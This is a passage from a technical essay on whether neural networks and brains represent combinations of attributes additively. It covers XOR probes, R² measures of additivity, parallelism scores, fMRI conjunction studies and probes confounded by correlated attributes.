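Results on other models were mixed. One researcher tested probes for the XOR of two features, Alice or Bob and the sentiment of an Amazon review, using 100,000 reviews and an unnamed internal model. Probes for the individual features exceeded 90% accuracy, but accuracy on the XOR varied by layer and reached at most 75%, which is the most a linear probe could achieve if the model encoded the two features only additively. The researcher had low confidence in this result, and the task differed from Marks's. In Pythia-70m, a very small model, another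 group's XOR probes exceeded 75% only in the last layer, at one point in training.

### Useful computation or by-product

Shah suggested that a network might learn to compute XORs because an extra direction for the XOR lets a later layer compute any yes-or-no function of the two attributes with a single weighted sum. The argument for mixed selectivity in the brain is much the same. Some XORs are also useful in themselves. Negation swaps true and false, so a network could compute the truth of a negated sentence as the XOR of has_not and the truth of the sentence without "not". The XOR of "true" and "banana" has no obvious use. A commenter suggested that early layers might compute many functions before the network has the information to select the useful ones, and that later layers discard most of them. If so, useless XORs should be rarer in networks that training has forced to be sparse or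 small.

Marks favored the explanation that a probe can read XORs as a by-product of other features. It may be useful for a network to represent "first name Michael AND last name Jordan" along a separate direction, which also lets a probe read the XOR of the two names. For arbitrary pairs like has_alice and has_not, a probe could instead add up weak signals from many features that each depend slightly on the combination. Marks still found it surprising that such signals would add up to almost perfect accuracy.

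Another commenter proposed that features interfere with one another. In a transformer, the attention heads that carry information about "Alice" may also carry information about "not". Each head has a limited amount of attention to distribute, so it may pass on a slightly weaker signal for "Alice" when "not" is present. The vector for "Alice" then depends on whether "not" is present, and a probe can detect the difference even though no part of the network is dedicated to computing an XOR. This explanation predicts a small interaction remainder, which fits the finding that the XOR ranks low among the principal components.

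Whatever the reason some XORs are readable, not every possible XOR can be. N features have about 2^N XORs, counting combinations of three or more. Forster's theorem, which concerns how many dimensions are needed to separate points linearly, implies that reading all of these XORs takes roughly 2^(N/2) coordinates. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 coordinates, enough to read every XOR of at most 24 features. Shah expected XORs of three or more features to be much weaker than XORs of two, whether the XORs were useful or accidental.

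Later work has made the by-product view more plausible. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network with one hidden layer to compute the AND of every pair of 100 inputs, with three inputs active at a time. The network had 1,000 neurons for 4,950 pairs, so it couldn't give each pair its own neuron. It learned a simple scheme in which each neuron has either a small positive weight (about 0.1) or a larger negative one (about −0.25) for each input. For any two inputs, such as "red" and "apple", this produces four groups of neurons. Group A has positive weights for both, group B1 only for "red", group B2 only for "apple", and group C for neither. With a constant of 0.05 and no interference from other inputs, their outputs are:

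| Input | A | B1 | B2 | C | AND: 4(A + C − B1 − B2) | XOR: (20/3)(B1 + B2 − 2C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Apple only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Red only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The training task didn't include XOR, but a weighted sum of the same neurons produces it. The four groups respond in linearly independent ways, so a different weighted sum produces each of the other yes-or-no functions of the two inputs.

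Combinations can be readable even when the neurons are untrained. When Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout, the readout weights followed a similar pattern. According to Shi and colleagues, Hänni's group proved that suitable random one-layer networks already make all pairwise ANDs readable, with an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of neurons. These ANDs come from the nonlinear neurons, unlike those in an additive code. A probe for a combination may therefore succeed because of functions already present in random activations.

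This seems to conflict with Marks's result for the shuffled network, but the theory uses a readout constructed from the network's known weights. Marks's probe had to learn its readout from about 2,400 examples, fewer than its 5,120 weights, on a flawed split. An experiment by Fabien Roger suggests redundancy also matters. Roger passed lists of +1s and −1s through ten randomly initialised MLPs. XOR became readable when the input contained many copies of each feature, but not when it contained only one. Real language models represent many features redundantly, and shuffling their weights may destroy much of that redundancy.

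### How XOR directions could spoil other probes

If XORs are everywhere, ordinary probes can fail too. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for "red" only on pears. Among pears, "red" and "red XOR apple" always have the same value, so the probe will use both directions. Among apples, "red XOR apple" means "not red". Marks argued that if both directions vary equally, their contributions cancel and the probe does no better than chance on apples. To prevent this, the training data would have to vary every feature that the network represents, including ones the researcher has never thought of.

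Shah replied that this is a familiar failure, in which a probe relies on something that correlates with its target in the training data. The failure is also much less severe if the attribute varies more than the XOR. If the colour coordinate is twice as large as the XOR coordinate, as in the toy code with the product term, a colour probe trained on pears still classifies every apple correctly, but with a smaller margin.

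Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, turn this argument into a formula. They compare the change from green to red in two contexts, such as apples and pears, by the cosine of the angle between the two change vectors. The cosine is 1 if the changes point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In a simplified setting with two attributes of two values each,

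α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν)

where α is the cosine and ν is the variance along the XOR direction divided by the variance along the attribute's direction. In the toy code with the product term, ν = 0.5² / 1² = 0.25, so α = 0.6. This matches the angle between (2, 0, 1), which is the change from green to red for apples, and (2, 0, −1), the change for pears.

The cosine largely determines how well the probe transfers. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the error rate in the new context is about

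Φ(−α·‖Δ‖ / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, ‖Δ‖ is the length of the change vector in the new context, and σ is the spread of scores for the same combination. With a spread of 0.5, a colour probe trained on toy pears has an error rate of about 1.3% on pears and 9% on apples. If the XOR varies as much as the colour, α is 0 and the error on apples is 50%, as Marks predicted. If the XOR varies more, α is negative and the probe does worse than chance.

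In practice, probes often transfer reasonably well. Marks's probe for truth, trained on Alice's statements, worked on Bob's, but a probe trained on unnegated statements did less well on negated ones. Newgas gives a reason why probes might learn an attribute even when its XOR with another attribute is readable. In the toy circuit, reading a single input takes weights of 8/3 and 4 on the groups of neurons, while reading XOR takes weights of 20/3 and 40/3. Training usually penalizes large weights, which tends to favour the attribute.

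The reason attributes vary more than their XORs is less obvious. Shah argued that networks put more resources into useful features, and that accidental ones are naturally weak. Yang and colleagues derive a more precise answer for simple linear networks with one hidden layer. At the end of training, ν is the geometric mean of its values in the input data and in the training targets. If the targets encode colour and shape separately, they contain no XOR component, and ν falls to zero. When a network is trained to predict the next word of a text, ν need not fall to zero, because the targets can depend on combinations.

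Yang and colleagues prove that, in very wide networks, two common kinds of nonlinear function never bring a positive α closer to 1 and generally reduce it. They checked this on trained transformers by replacing the nonlinear function just before the layer of interest with one that leaves its input unchanged. In the vision model DINOv3, this raised or preserved α for shape across colours at every layer. In the language model Gemma 4, it raised α for all 18 concepts tested, such as the change from an English word to its Spanish translation. Probes transferred at least as well as before for 17 of the concepts, although average accuracy rose by only about one percentage point. These results fit the view that much of the interaction remainder is a side effect of nonlinear processing.

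### What XOR decoding shows

If a linear probe clearly beats 75% on new examples in which the four combinations are equally common, the representation very likely has an interaction remainder. The main alternative explanation is a flaw in the data. For example, if most of the photographs of red apples and green pears came from the same shop, an XOR probe could succeed by detecting the shop's lighting, even if the code is additive.

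Decoding XOR rules out a purely additive code, but it doesn't show which other code the network uses. A probe can read XOR from a dedicated code, from a multiplicative code with linearly independent attribute vectors, or from an additive code with a small product term. Accuracy is also a poor measure of the remainder's size, which has to be measured separately. If the third coordinate of the toy code were 0.001 instead of 0.5, a probe could give it 500 times the weight and still score 100%, provided that the noise in that coordinate was even smaller.

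The remainder need not involve red apples in particular, either. With two colours and two fruits, a network that has a special coordinate for green pears and represents everything else additively passes the same XOR test as a network with a special coordinate for red apples. More colours and fruits would help to locate the interaction, but the network might still not use it. Shi and colleagues stress that later layers may ignore a function that a probe can read. Finding out whether they do requires experiments that change the representation and observe the network's behaviour.

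## Measuring how far a representation is a sum of its attributes

An XOR probe can detect an interaction remainder but can't measure its size. A more direct approach is to fit the best sum of attribute vectors and measure how much of the representation it misses.

In *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024) call concept vectors compositional if the vector for a combination is a weighted sum of the vectors for its parts. This is their version of a definition they trace to work by Andreas (2019) on compositional representations and by Trager and colleagues (2023) on pretrained embeddings. To get a vector for "red", they average a model's representations of everything red.

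### Averaging, adding and subtracting

With equally many inputs for every combination, the procedure is short:

1. Subtract the average of all representations from each representation.
2. For each attribute value, average the results over all inputs that have it. This gives the value's vector.
3. Predict each representation by adding the vectors for its values.
4. Subtract the prediction. The difference is the interaction remainder, plus any noise.
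5. Compute R² = 1 − (sum of squared lengths of the differences) / (sum of squared lengths of the centred representations from step 1).

No other choice of attribute vectors gives a higher R². A purely additive code without noise scores 1.

In the toy code with the product term, the overall average is zero. The vector for "red" is the average of (1, 1, 0.5) and (1, −1, −0.5), which is (1, 0, 0), and the vector for "apple" is (0, 1, 0). The prediction for a red apple is therefore (1, 1, 0), and the remainder is (0, 0, 0.5). The remainder has a squared length of 0.25 and the whole vector 2.25. The same is true of the other three combinations, so

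R² = 1 − 0.25/2.25 = 2/2.25 ≈ 0.89.

Yet a probe that uses only the third coordinate decodes XOR perfectly. If that coordinate were 0.1 instead of 0.5, R² would be 0.995, and the probe would still be perfect as long as there was no noise. So a representation can be almost entirely additive and still contain an interaction that a probe can decode.

The R² of a code with no reusable parts can also mislead, because it is above zero and depends on the number of attribute values. The dedicated toy code, for example, has an R² of 2/3, because its four centred vectors vary along three independent dimensions and sums of attribute vectors cover two of them. With 10 colours and 20 kinds of object, a dedicated code of the same type varies along 199 dimensions, of which sums cover 28, so its R² is only 0.14. An R² of 0.6 would therefore be unimpressive for two colours and two fruits but strong evidence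 of additive structure in the larger set.

Simple averages also require balanced data. If most of the red things in a dataset are apples, the average for "red" includes a lot of "apple". Uselis and colleagues faced this problem with ImageNet-AO, a set of images each labelled with an adjective and a noun. They used 80 adjectives and 80 nouns, but had only 3,243 images for 6,400 possible pairs. They solved a system of linear equations for all 160 vectors at once, one for each adjective and noun, instead of averaging.

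### Other reasons for a low or high R²

Noise lowers R² even when the code is additive. Suppose that pictures of the same combination vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each of the three coordinates of the additive toy code. R² then falls from 1 to 2/2.75, or about 0.73, when measured on individual pictures. If the researcher first averages 25 pictures of each combination, R² rises above 0.99. To tell a real interaction from noise, the researcher can also compute the remainders separately on two halves of the pictures. A real interaction should look similar in both halves, unlike noise.

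Rescaling can create a real remainder where the original code had none. CLIP-type models usually scale their final vectors to length 1, so that only direction matters. Take an additive code with red = (3, 0), green = (1, 0), apple = (0, 2) and pear = (0, 1):

| Combination | Sum | Scaled to length 1 | Total of the scaled coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red apple | (3, 2) | (0.832, 0.555) | 1.387 |
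| Red pear | (3, 1) | (0.949, 0.316) | 1.265 |
| Green apple | (1, 2) | (0.447, 0.894) | 1.342 |
| Green pear | (1, 1) | (0.707, 0.707) | 1.414 |

Before scaling, changing green to red adds (2, 0) to either fruit. After scaling, it adds about (0.385, −0.340) to an apple and (0.242, −0.391) to a pear. R² is still 0.98, but XOR can now be read from the totals in the last column, which are above 1.36 for the red apple and the green pear and below 1.36 for the other two. Nothing in this network represents red apples as such. XOR becomes readable because scaling moves the points from a flat arrangement onto a circle, where a straight line can separate the two middle points from the other two.

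A few dominant dimensions can instead make R² too high. If colour accounts for nearly all the variation in a representation, a sum of attribute vectors will explain nearly all of it, even if the remaining variation doesn't fit a sum. Uselis and colleagues construct a two-attribute example in which the representation contains no information about the second attribute, yet R² is 0.991. They correct for this by whitening, which rotates the representations onto their principal components and rescales each component to the same variance. Whitening lowers R² to 0.564 in this example and from 0.813 to 0.509 in another.

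Whitening doesn't affect the score of a perfectly additive code, but it exaggerates small interactions. In the toy code with the product term, whitening doubles the third coordinate from 0.5 to 1, and R² falls from 0.89 to 2/3, the same as for the dedicated code. A third coordinate of 0.001 would also give 2/3. A whitened R² therefore depends on how many of the varying dimensions are additive, and hardly at all on how much each originally varied. It makes sense to report R² both with and without whitening.

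### Does generalising require an additive code?

Uselis and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect additive codes. They consider linear probes that have to recognise attribute values in new combinations, and make three requirements:

- Divisibility: for every combination, there is a region of the representation space in which the probes give the right value for every attribute.
- Transferability: probes trained on any permitted training set classify all combinations correctly.
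- Stability: probes trained on different permitted sets assign the same probabilities to every input.

Their theorem covers k attributes with two values each and one vector per combination. The probes are linear and trained by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, which penalises a probe for giving the correct answer a low probability. The theorem allows two types of training set. One contains 2^(k−1) + 1 combinations, just over half of the total. The other contains only k + 1: a starting combination and the k combinations that differ from it in one attribute. If all three requirements hold, the code must be exactly additive, and the change vectors for different attributes must be at right angles. Conversely, a code with these two properties meets the requirements.

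The proof is easiest to follow with two attributes. Suppose the training set is a green pear, a red pear and a green apple. On data that a linear probe can separate, gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest from the nearest examples on either side. The proof scales the scores so that these nearest examples get +1 or −1. The red pear is the only red example, so it must be one of these nearest examples and score +1 for colour. Every combination is the only example of its colour in some permitted training set, and stability requires all these sets to produce the same probe. Every red combination must therefore score +1 and every green one −1, whatever the fruit.

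The weights of a maximum-margin probe also point along the shortest line between the two classes. Given these fixed scores, algebra shows that this line always joins two things that differ only in colour. The change from green to red is then the same vector for apples as for pears, which makes the code additive. Changing the fruit doesn't alter the colour score, so the vector for changing fruit is at right angles to the colour probe's weights, and hence to the vector for changing colour.

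Stability is harder to satisfy than transferability, as the toy code with the product term shows. A colour probe trained on the same three combinations has weights proportional to (2, −0.4, −0.8). It gives the red pear a score of +1, the two green fruits −1 and the held-out red apple +1/3, which is on the correct side of the boundary but much closer to it. The same happens with the other three training sets, for fruit as well as colour, so the code satisfies transferability. It fails stability because each training set produces a different probe. A network could therefore classify every new combination correctly using a code that isn't additive.

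Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealisation. They also show that without it, linear probes can classify every combination correctly while R² ranges from 0.32 to 0.83 in their examples. They defend the requirement on the grounds that boundaries may otherwise pass arbitrarily close to the data and move whenever someone retrains the probes. That is a good reason to want approximate stability, but approximate stability presumably leads only to approximate additivity, and the theorem doesn't bound the remainder in that case.

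The other assumptions are also restrictive. A network with nonlinear layers after the one being studied could generalise well even if that layer isn't additive. Uselis and colleagues treat such later layers as part of the encoder, so their result applies only to the input of the final linear step. The theorem also keeps the encoder fixed and retrains only the probes, whereas a real encoder learns from one particular dataset. It doesn't cover different pictures of the same combination or attributes with more than two values, although the experiments include both.

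### How additive are vision models?

Uselis and colleagues measured R² in more than two dozen pretrained encoders from the CLIP, SigLIP (a relative of CLIP) and DINO families. They used three main datasets, each containing every combination of its attribute values. The largest, dSprites, shows a simple figure in 180,000 combinations of shape, colour, size, orientation, and horizontal and vertical position. PUG-Animal contains computer-rendered animals with varying backgrounds, sizes and textures, and MPI3D contains photographs of real objects.

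Before computing R², they trained linear probes for all the attributes and kept only the part of each representation in the span of the probes' weights (all weighted sums of them). This removes information unrelated to the labelled attributes. They then whitened the result. The trained models had an R² of about 0.4 to 0.6, and the random baseline 0.12 to 0.42. Although these ranges overlap slightly, every model beat the baseline on each dataset. The models' representations are thus partly additive, but much of the variation remains unexplained.

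The projection strongly affects what this score means. In the toy code with the product term, probes trained on all four combinations have weights along the first two coordinates only, so projecting onto them deletes the product term and raises R² to 1. The dedicated toy code also scores 1, because its colour probe has weights proportional to (1, 1, −1, −1) and its fruit probe (1, −1, 1, −1), and the four combinations form a square along these two directions. The measure becomes informative when some combinations are missing from the probes' training data. In a dedicated code, the probes would then have no weight on the missing combinations' coordinates, and no sum of attribute vectors could make up for this. This may be why Uselis and colleagues found that R² jumps when the probes' training data approaches the complete set of combinations. Their main experiments trained on only 10% of the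 combinations, where the problem should be much smaller.

They also examined what was left after subtracting the sums. The remainder was spread over many dimensions, with none dominating, and they conclude that it has no particular structure. But a dedicated code, with a separate vector for every combination, would leave a similar remainder. With 10 colours and 20 kinds, that remainder would be spread evenly over all 171 dimensions of the interaction space. An even spread therefore doesn't show whether the remainder is noise or a dedicated code.

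The theorem also predicts that value vectors for different attributes are at right angles. For each pair of centred value vectors, Uselis and colleagues computed the absolute value of the cosine, which is 0 at right angles and 1 if the vectors lie along the same line. The average was about 0.53 to 0.55 for two values of the same attribute and 0.09 to 0.12 for values of different attributes. In an untrained network, the average for different attributes was 0.32, so training seems to push attributes towards right angles. The contrast was much smaller on ImageNet-AO. For one CLIP model, the average was 0.10 between nouns, 0.14 between adjectives and 0.07 between the two groups.

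Right angles are weak evidence for an additive code, though. Stein and colleagues prove that if every combination has its own random vector, the average vectors for values of different attributes will be nearly orthogonal in a space with many dimensions. In the dedicated toy code, for example, the centred vectors for "red" (0.25, 0.25, −0.25, −0.25) and "apple" (0.25, −0.25, 0.25, −0.25) are exactly at right angles.

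Stein and colleagues use a test of additivity that has the same weakness. They measured how similar each representation was to the vectors for its parts, then trained a linear model to use these similarities to predict whether a combination was present. On photographs of birds in three colours and three sizes, the mean average precision (how well the scores rank the correct examples first) was 0.808, compared with 0.445 for random vectors. But red apples in a dedicated code also score highest on "red" and "apple" together, so that code would pass the test too.

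The result of most practical interest is that encoders with a higher R² were also better at recognising attribute values in held-out combinations, on all three datasets. An untrained CLIP-type network had the lowest R² and the lowest accuracy. This correlation persisted when Uselis and colleagues varied the share of combinations used for training from 0.1% to 99.9%, although it flattened where accuracy was close to 100%. It also appeared on PUG-Animal and ImageNet-AO when they replaced the trained probes with CLIP-style text vectors, such as the one for "A picture of a small object".

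This fits the theory, but some of it may come from the method, because R² and accuracy depend on the same probes. The probes' weights determine which part of the representation R² covers. A probe that has fitted peculiarities of its training combinations will do badly on new ones, and may also pick out a less additive part of the space. The models also differ in many other ways, including size and training data. A stronger test would be to change the additivity of a single model and see whether its accuracy changes.

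### Three tests from neuroscience

Neuroscientists have their own tests for such codes in the activity of groups of neurons. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues combined three of them in *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex* (2020).

Cross-condition generalisation performance is a linear classifier's accuracy on combinations left out of its training. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* gives the example of a classifier trained to tell triangles from circles using only red stimuli, then tested on blue ones.

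The parallelism score, α in Yang and colleagues' formula, is the cosine between an attribute's change vectors in different contexts. It measures the geometry directly, while cross-condition generalisation also depends on the noise.

Shattering dimensionality is the average accuracy of linear classifiers over every way of splitting the conditions into two equal groups, including splits with no obvious meaning. Four colour-fruit combinations can be split in three ways (by colour, by fruit and by XOR), and eight conditions can be split in 35.

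The three toy codes, without noise, give these results:

| Code | R² | Parallelism score for colour | Colour probe trained on pears, tested on apples | Equal sortings that a linear probe can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1 | 1 | All correct | 2 of 3 |
| Additive plus product term | 0.89 | 0.6 | All correct, with a smaller margin | 3 of 3 |
| Dedicated | 0.67 | 0 | Chance | 3 of 3 |

A multiplicative code can fall anywhere on this scale. The change from green to red is (u(red) − u(green)) ⊗ v(apple) for an apple and (u(red) − u(green)) ⊗ v(pear) for a pear. The cosine between these two changes equals the cosine between v(apple) and v(pear). If the fruit vectors are at right angles, the code looks dedicated. If they have a large component in common, it looks almost additive. The toy code with the product term is, apart from a constant and overall scale, the tensor product of (1,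 ±0.5) for colour and (1, ±0.5) for fruit. The cosine between (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) is 0.6, which matches the table. These tests therefore can't show whether a network multiplies attribute vectors. They also can't detect a binding signal when there is only one object, because adding the same label to every representation leaves the differences unchanged.

A single population can both transfer well and allow many different readouts. In the toy code with the product term, if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in every coordinate, a colour probe trained on pears is still about 91% accurate on apples, as calculated earlier. Probes trained on all four combinations reach about 98% for colour and fruit and 84% for XOR, so the shattering dimensionality is about 93%. Transfer works because the additive part is large, while the small product term makes XOR decodable.

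Bernardi and colleagues found this mixture in monkeys. They recorded neurons in the hippocampus (a region important for memory) and two parts of the prefrontal cortex while the animals performed a task whose rules repeatedly reversed. The populations represented several task variables in a form that transferred across conditions, but linear classifiers could also decode many other groupings. Simulated neural networks had similar representations. An abstract from the same project, in the *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2019), gives a reason for keeping the extra detail. A population that represented an abstract variable by discarding everything about individual examples would have room for only one such variable.

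Courellis and colleagues (2024) extended this work to people, using recordings from single neurons in neurosurgical patients solving an inference task. Abstract representations emerged in the hippocampus as the patients made inferences. In *The shape of our thoughts*, the team suggests that the hippocampus is important for quickly learning and applying abstract knowledge.

The monkey results are compatible with Rigotti and colleagues' arguments for mixed selectivity, because high dimensionality requires some nonlinear mixing, but not so much that it destroys the additive structure. The results also suggest that, for artificial networks, asking whether a code is additive is less useful than asking whether its nonadditive remainder is small enough for probes to transfer and large enough, relative to the noise, for later layers to read.

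### Comparing wholes with sums in the human brain

Researchers can rarely record from single neurons in people, so most human studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). It measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels, each containing a great many neurons. These studies treat the pattern of responses across voxels as the representation.

One design uses three visual features, A, B and C, which appear alone or together. Researchers add the response patterns to A and BC, then compare the total with those for B + AC and C + AB. Each total covers the same three features and two displays, so any response common to all displays cancels out in the comparison. In an additive code, the totals should be equal. Erez and colleagues used this contrast and found that patterns in the perirhinal cortex, an area near the end of the brain's pathway for recognising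 objects, carried information about particular combinations, which neuroscientists call conjunctions.

However, the totals can differ even without neurons dedicated to conjunctions. Suppose a voxel's response is the square root of its total input, and A contributes 9, B 16 and C nothing. The responses to A and BC are then 3 and 4, which sum to 7, while the responses to AB and C are 5 and 0, which sum to 5. Saturation alone produces this interaction, much as scaling to length 1 did in the earlier example.

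Another design relies on fMRI being slow enough to sum the responses to alternating stimuli. *Coding and binding of color and form in visual cortex* (2010) used red or green spirals that turned clockwise or counterclockwise. *Representation of color, form, and their conjunction across the human ventral visual pathway* describes the critical comparison. In some blocks, a red clockwise spiral alternated with a green counterclockwise one, and in others, a red counterclockwise spiral alternated with a green clockwise one. Both kinds of block contain the same colours and directions, so their summed responses differ only if the code has an interaction remainder, as with the two pairs of fruit earlier.

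Classifiers could tell the two kinds of block apart using activity in the relatively early visual areas V1 to V4. The voxels most informative about conjunctions weren't the ones most informative about colour or form alone, which suggests that separate populations of neurons encode them. *Mapping the dynamics of visual feature coding* used similarly matched sets of stimuli and found that information about conjunctions generally appeared later than that about single features. This suggests that the brain needs additional processing to compute conjunctions.

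Both of these designs test whether there is any interaction. Cowell, Leger and Serences (2017), in *Feature-coding transitions to conjunction-coding with progression through human visual cortex*, instead asked whether feature-coding or conjunction-coding dominates in each area. They built 16 objects from four features, each with two values. Two features described the object's outline and two the fineness of its texture. Eight people viewed the objects during two scanning sessions. For each area, they trained four classifiers, one per feature, and a fifth to distinguish all 16 objects.

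They then used the feature classifiers' answers to predict the 16-way classifier's accuracy. For example, if each feature classifier were right 70% of the time and their errors were independent, all four would be right on about 24% of trials. The Feature Conjunction Index is the logarithm of the ratio between the 16-way classifier's actual accuracy and this prediction. In an area where the 16-way classifier was right 30% of the time, the index would be positive, which indicates conjunction coding. If it was right only 18% of the time, the index would be negative, which indicates feature coding.

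A linear classifier can recognise a whole object by combining evidence about its features, but Cowell and colleagues explain that the index can still tell feature codes from conjunction codes because of noise. In a feature code, noise that hides one feature leaves the classifiers for the other three intact but impairs the 16-way classifier, which relies on all four. In a conjunction code, the 16-way classification is easier than the feature classifications. In simulated data with 256 voxels, the index was never positive for feature codes or negative for conjunction codes.

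In the real data, early visual areas had more information about features, while parts of the inferior temporal and posterior parietal cortex had more about whole objects. The index thus changed from negative to positive along both of the brain's main visual pathways. But the index shows only which code dominates. The simulations used voxels that responded purely to a feature or purely to an object, so an area with a negative index could still have a sizeable interaction remainder. The index also goes to zero for either code when noise is low enough for all the classifiers to be perfect, so it can't be applied directly to artificial networks, where probes are often nearly perfect.

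Results have been less consistent for colour and shape, the pair of attributes closest to the red apple. Xu, Swinchoski and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive shape and color representation in visual working memory for colored objects*, had twelve people look at red or green bicycles and couches and then remember them for about 11 seconds. They trained classifiers on brain activity to distinguish bicycles from couches in one colour, then tested them in the same colour or the other. While people were looking at the objects, the classifiers did as well in the new colour as in the old one throughout the occipitotemporal cortex, which includes the main areas for recognising objects. During the delay, accuracy in the new colour dropped in areas that specialise in shape or colour. Xu and colleagues suggest that memory stores the two attributes in a partly combined form to save capacity.

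In earlier work, they had found the same independence of colour and shape during perception, especially for complex shapes, but they report that convolutional networks trained to recognise objects (an older type of vision model than the transformers above) mix colour and shape in their later layers. Not all brain studies have found this independence. In *Conjunctive representation of colors and shapes in human occipitotemporal and posterior parietal cortices*, Swinchoski, Taylor and Xu (2024) used cars, helicopters and ships in three colours, and found that shape classifiers did worse in a new colour whether people attended to shape, colour or both. They attribute the drop to attention to features of real-world objects. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the 2025 experiment, in which people also attended to the shape and colour of real-world objects, but no drop appeared until the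 delay.

Such experiments could easily miss small interactions. If a shape classifier is 70% accurate in its own colour, the formula from Yang and colleagues implies that a parallelism score of 0.6 would lower its accuracy in the other colour to about 62%. A score of 0.9 would lower it only to about 68%, and a drop of two percentage points is hard to detect with 12 people. Averaging within voxels could also hide interactions, since neighbouring neurons that respond to different combinations may cancel each other out. Finding no drop is therefore good evidence that colour and shape are mostly additive during perception, but it doesn't rule out a small remainder like the one in the toy code.

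## Attributes that are correlated or change each other's meaning

In real data, some combinations of colour and fruit are more common than others, and "red" is a different red on an apple than on a pear. The toy examples so far have treated colour and fruit as independent, with all four combinations equally common and the same red on both fruits.

### How a probe for "red" can end up detecting apples

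Suppose a set of 1,000 photographs contains the following fruit:

| | Apple | Pear |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 450 | 10 |
| Green | 50 | 490 |

A probe for "red" that detects only whether the fruit is an apple scores 94%, because it is right about the 450 red apples and the 490 green pears. A probe for "apple" that detects only the colour red gets the same score. A probe for "red apple" that classifies everything red as a red apple scores 99%, because its only mistakes are the ten red pears. These shortcuts cause errors only in the rare cells of the table, the green apples and the red pears. The first probe gets all of those wrong, so its average accuracy over the four combinations is 50%.

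In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, beards and neckties both appear mostly on men. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) finds that probes for the two have similar directions. *ICON decomposition* (2026) reports that moving an image generator along the "necktie" direction also tends to add moustaches to the people in the pictures. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that linear probes for visual concepts often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that merely accompany the concept.

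A colour probe may also use "apple", even when colour alone gives the right answer every time. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a maximum-margin probe will use a correlated feature if that feature also separates the hardest examples, the ones closest to the boundary. In the additive toy code, suppose vivid fruit have a colour coordinate of 1 or −1 and dull fruit 0.5 or −0.5. The vivid fruit come in all four combinations, but every dull red fruit is an apple and every dull green one is a pear. A probe that uses only colour makes no mistakes and has a margin of 0.5. Adding a weight of 0.25 for "apple" raises the margin to about 0.73, so training produces that probe instead. A very dull red pear, with a colour coordinate of 0.2, then scores 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05, and the probe classifies it as green.

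A researcher who tries to delete "red" from a representation by removing the direction of this "red" probe also removes some of "apple". In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, the damage to the other attribute grew as the two attributes became more correlated, until a classifier for the other attribute did no better than chance.

*Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models* (2025) probed language models for several numerical attributes and found that some pairs of probe outputs were correlated at least as strongly as the attributes themselves. This suggests that the models themselves don't keep these attributes fully separate. But probes trained on data in which the attributes are correlated would produce the same result, so distinguishing the two explanations requires data in which they are uncorrelated.

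### Breaking the correlation

The cleanest remedy is fully crossed data, in which every combination appears equally often. Computer-rendered datasets such as dSprites are built this way. A researcher with existing photographs can rebalance them by discarding some or by weighting them. Keeping ten pictures of each combination leaves only 40 of the 1,000. Weighting the pictures so that each combination counts equally keeps all of them, but each red pear counts 45 times as much as a red apple. The weighted set is about as informative as 129 equally weighted pictures, and the ten red pears carry a quarter of the total weight, so anything peculiar to them can affect the results disproportionately.

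Testing on held-out combinations exposes a shortcut but doesn't stop a model from learning one. Holding out combinations can also create a shortcut: in a dataset of apples and pears, leaving out the red pears makes every red fruit in the training set an apple. Using more values of each attribute helps. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, arrange n values of one attribute and n of another in a grid, and train on exactly k combinations for each value. With ten colours, ten kinds of object and k = 5, "red" appears with five kinds and "apple" in five colours, so neither value determines the other.

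Researchers can also correct the directions after training. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* adds a penalty that pushes the directions of different concepts towards right angles, which made it easier to add or remove one concept without affecting the others. But because the penalty produces the right angles, they are not evidence that the network uses an additive code.

Crossed data has its own problem, because some combinations are rare or absent in the network's training data. Uselis and colleagues counted adjectives and nouns in the captions of LAION-400M, a huge collection of images from the web, and found that most pairs never occurred. Plausible pairs such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" were rare or missing. A network may therefore have an odd vector for a blue apple only because its training data contained none. Averaging over a full grid can also hide vectors dedicated to particular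 combinations, since the network can have learned these only for combinations that occurred in training. So it makes sense to measure the interaction remainder separately for common and rare combinations.

### When "red" is not one colour

The red of an apple differs from the red of hair or wine. If a dataset labels all of them "red", an additive code can look as if it stores combinations.

Suppose a network encodes how red an object is in the first coordinate, its kind in the second and how orange it is in the third. Red pears are a little orange, so the vectors are:

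| Combination | Vector |
|---|---|
| Red apple | (1, 1, 0) |
| Green apple | (−1, 1, 0) |
| Red pear | (0.6, −1, 0.4) |
| Green pear | (−1, −1, 0) |

The best sum of attribute vectors misses each of these four points by 0.1 in the first and third coordinates. The points no longer lie in a plane, so a linear probe can also read XOR. The network still stores only the shade and the kind of fruit and adds them up, and the remainder exists because the label "red" covers two shades.

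With pictures, a researcher can replace the colour words with measured colours and see whether the remainder disappears, which would show that it was a difference in shade. Rendering every object in the same red also works, but it brings back the problem of unfamiliar combinations, since hair is rarely the red of an apple. Neither check is possible with text, because the word "red" is the same in "red hair" and "red wine" and any difference in shade has to come from the model.

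Linguists distinguish adjectives by how they combine with nouns. *Interacting Conceptual Spaces I* (2017) gives three classes, following Kamp and Partee (1995):

- Intersective: the phrase covers whatever fits both words. A yellow car is yellow and a car.
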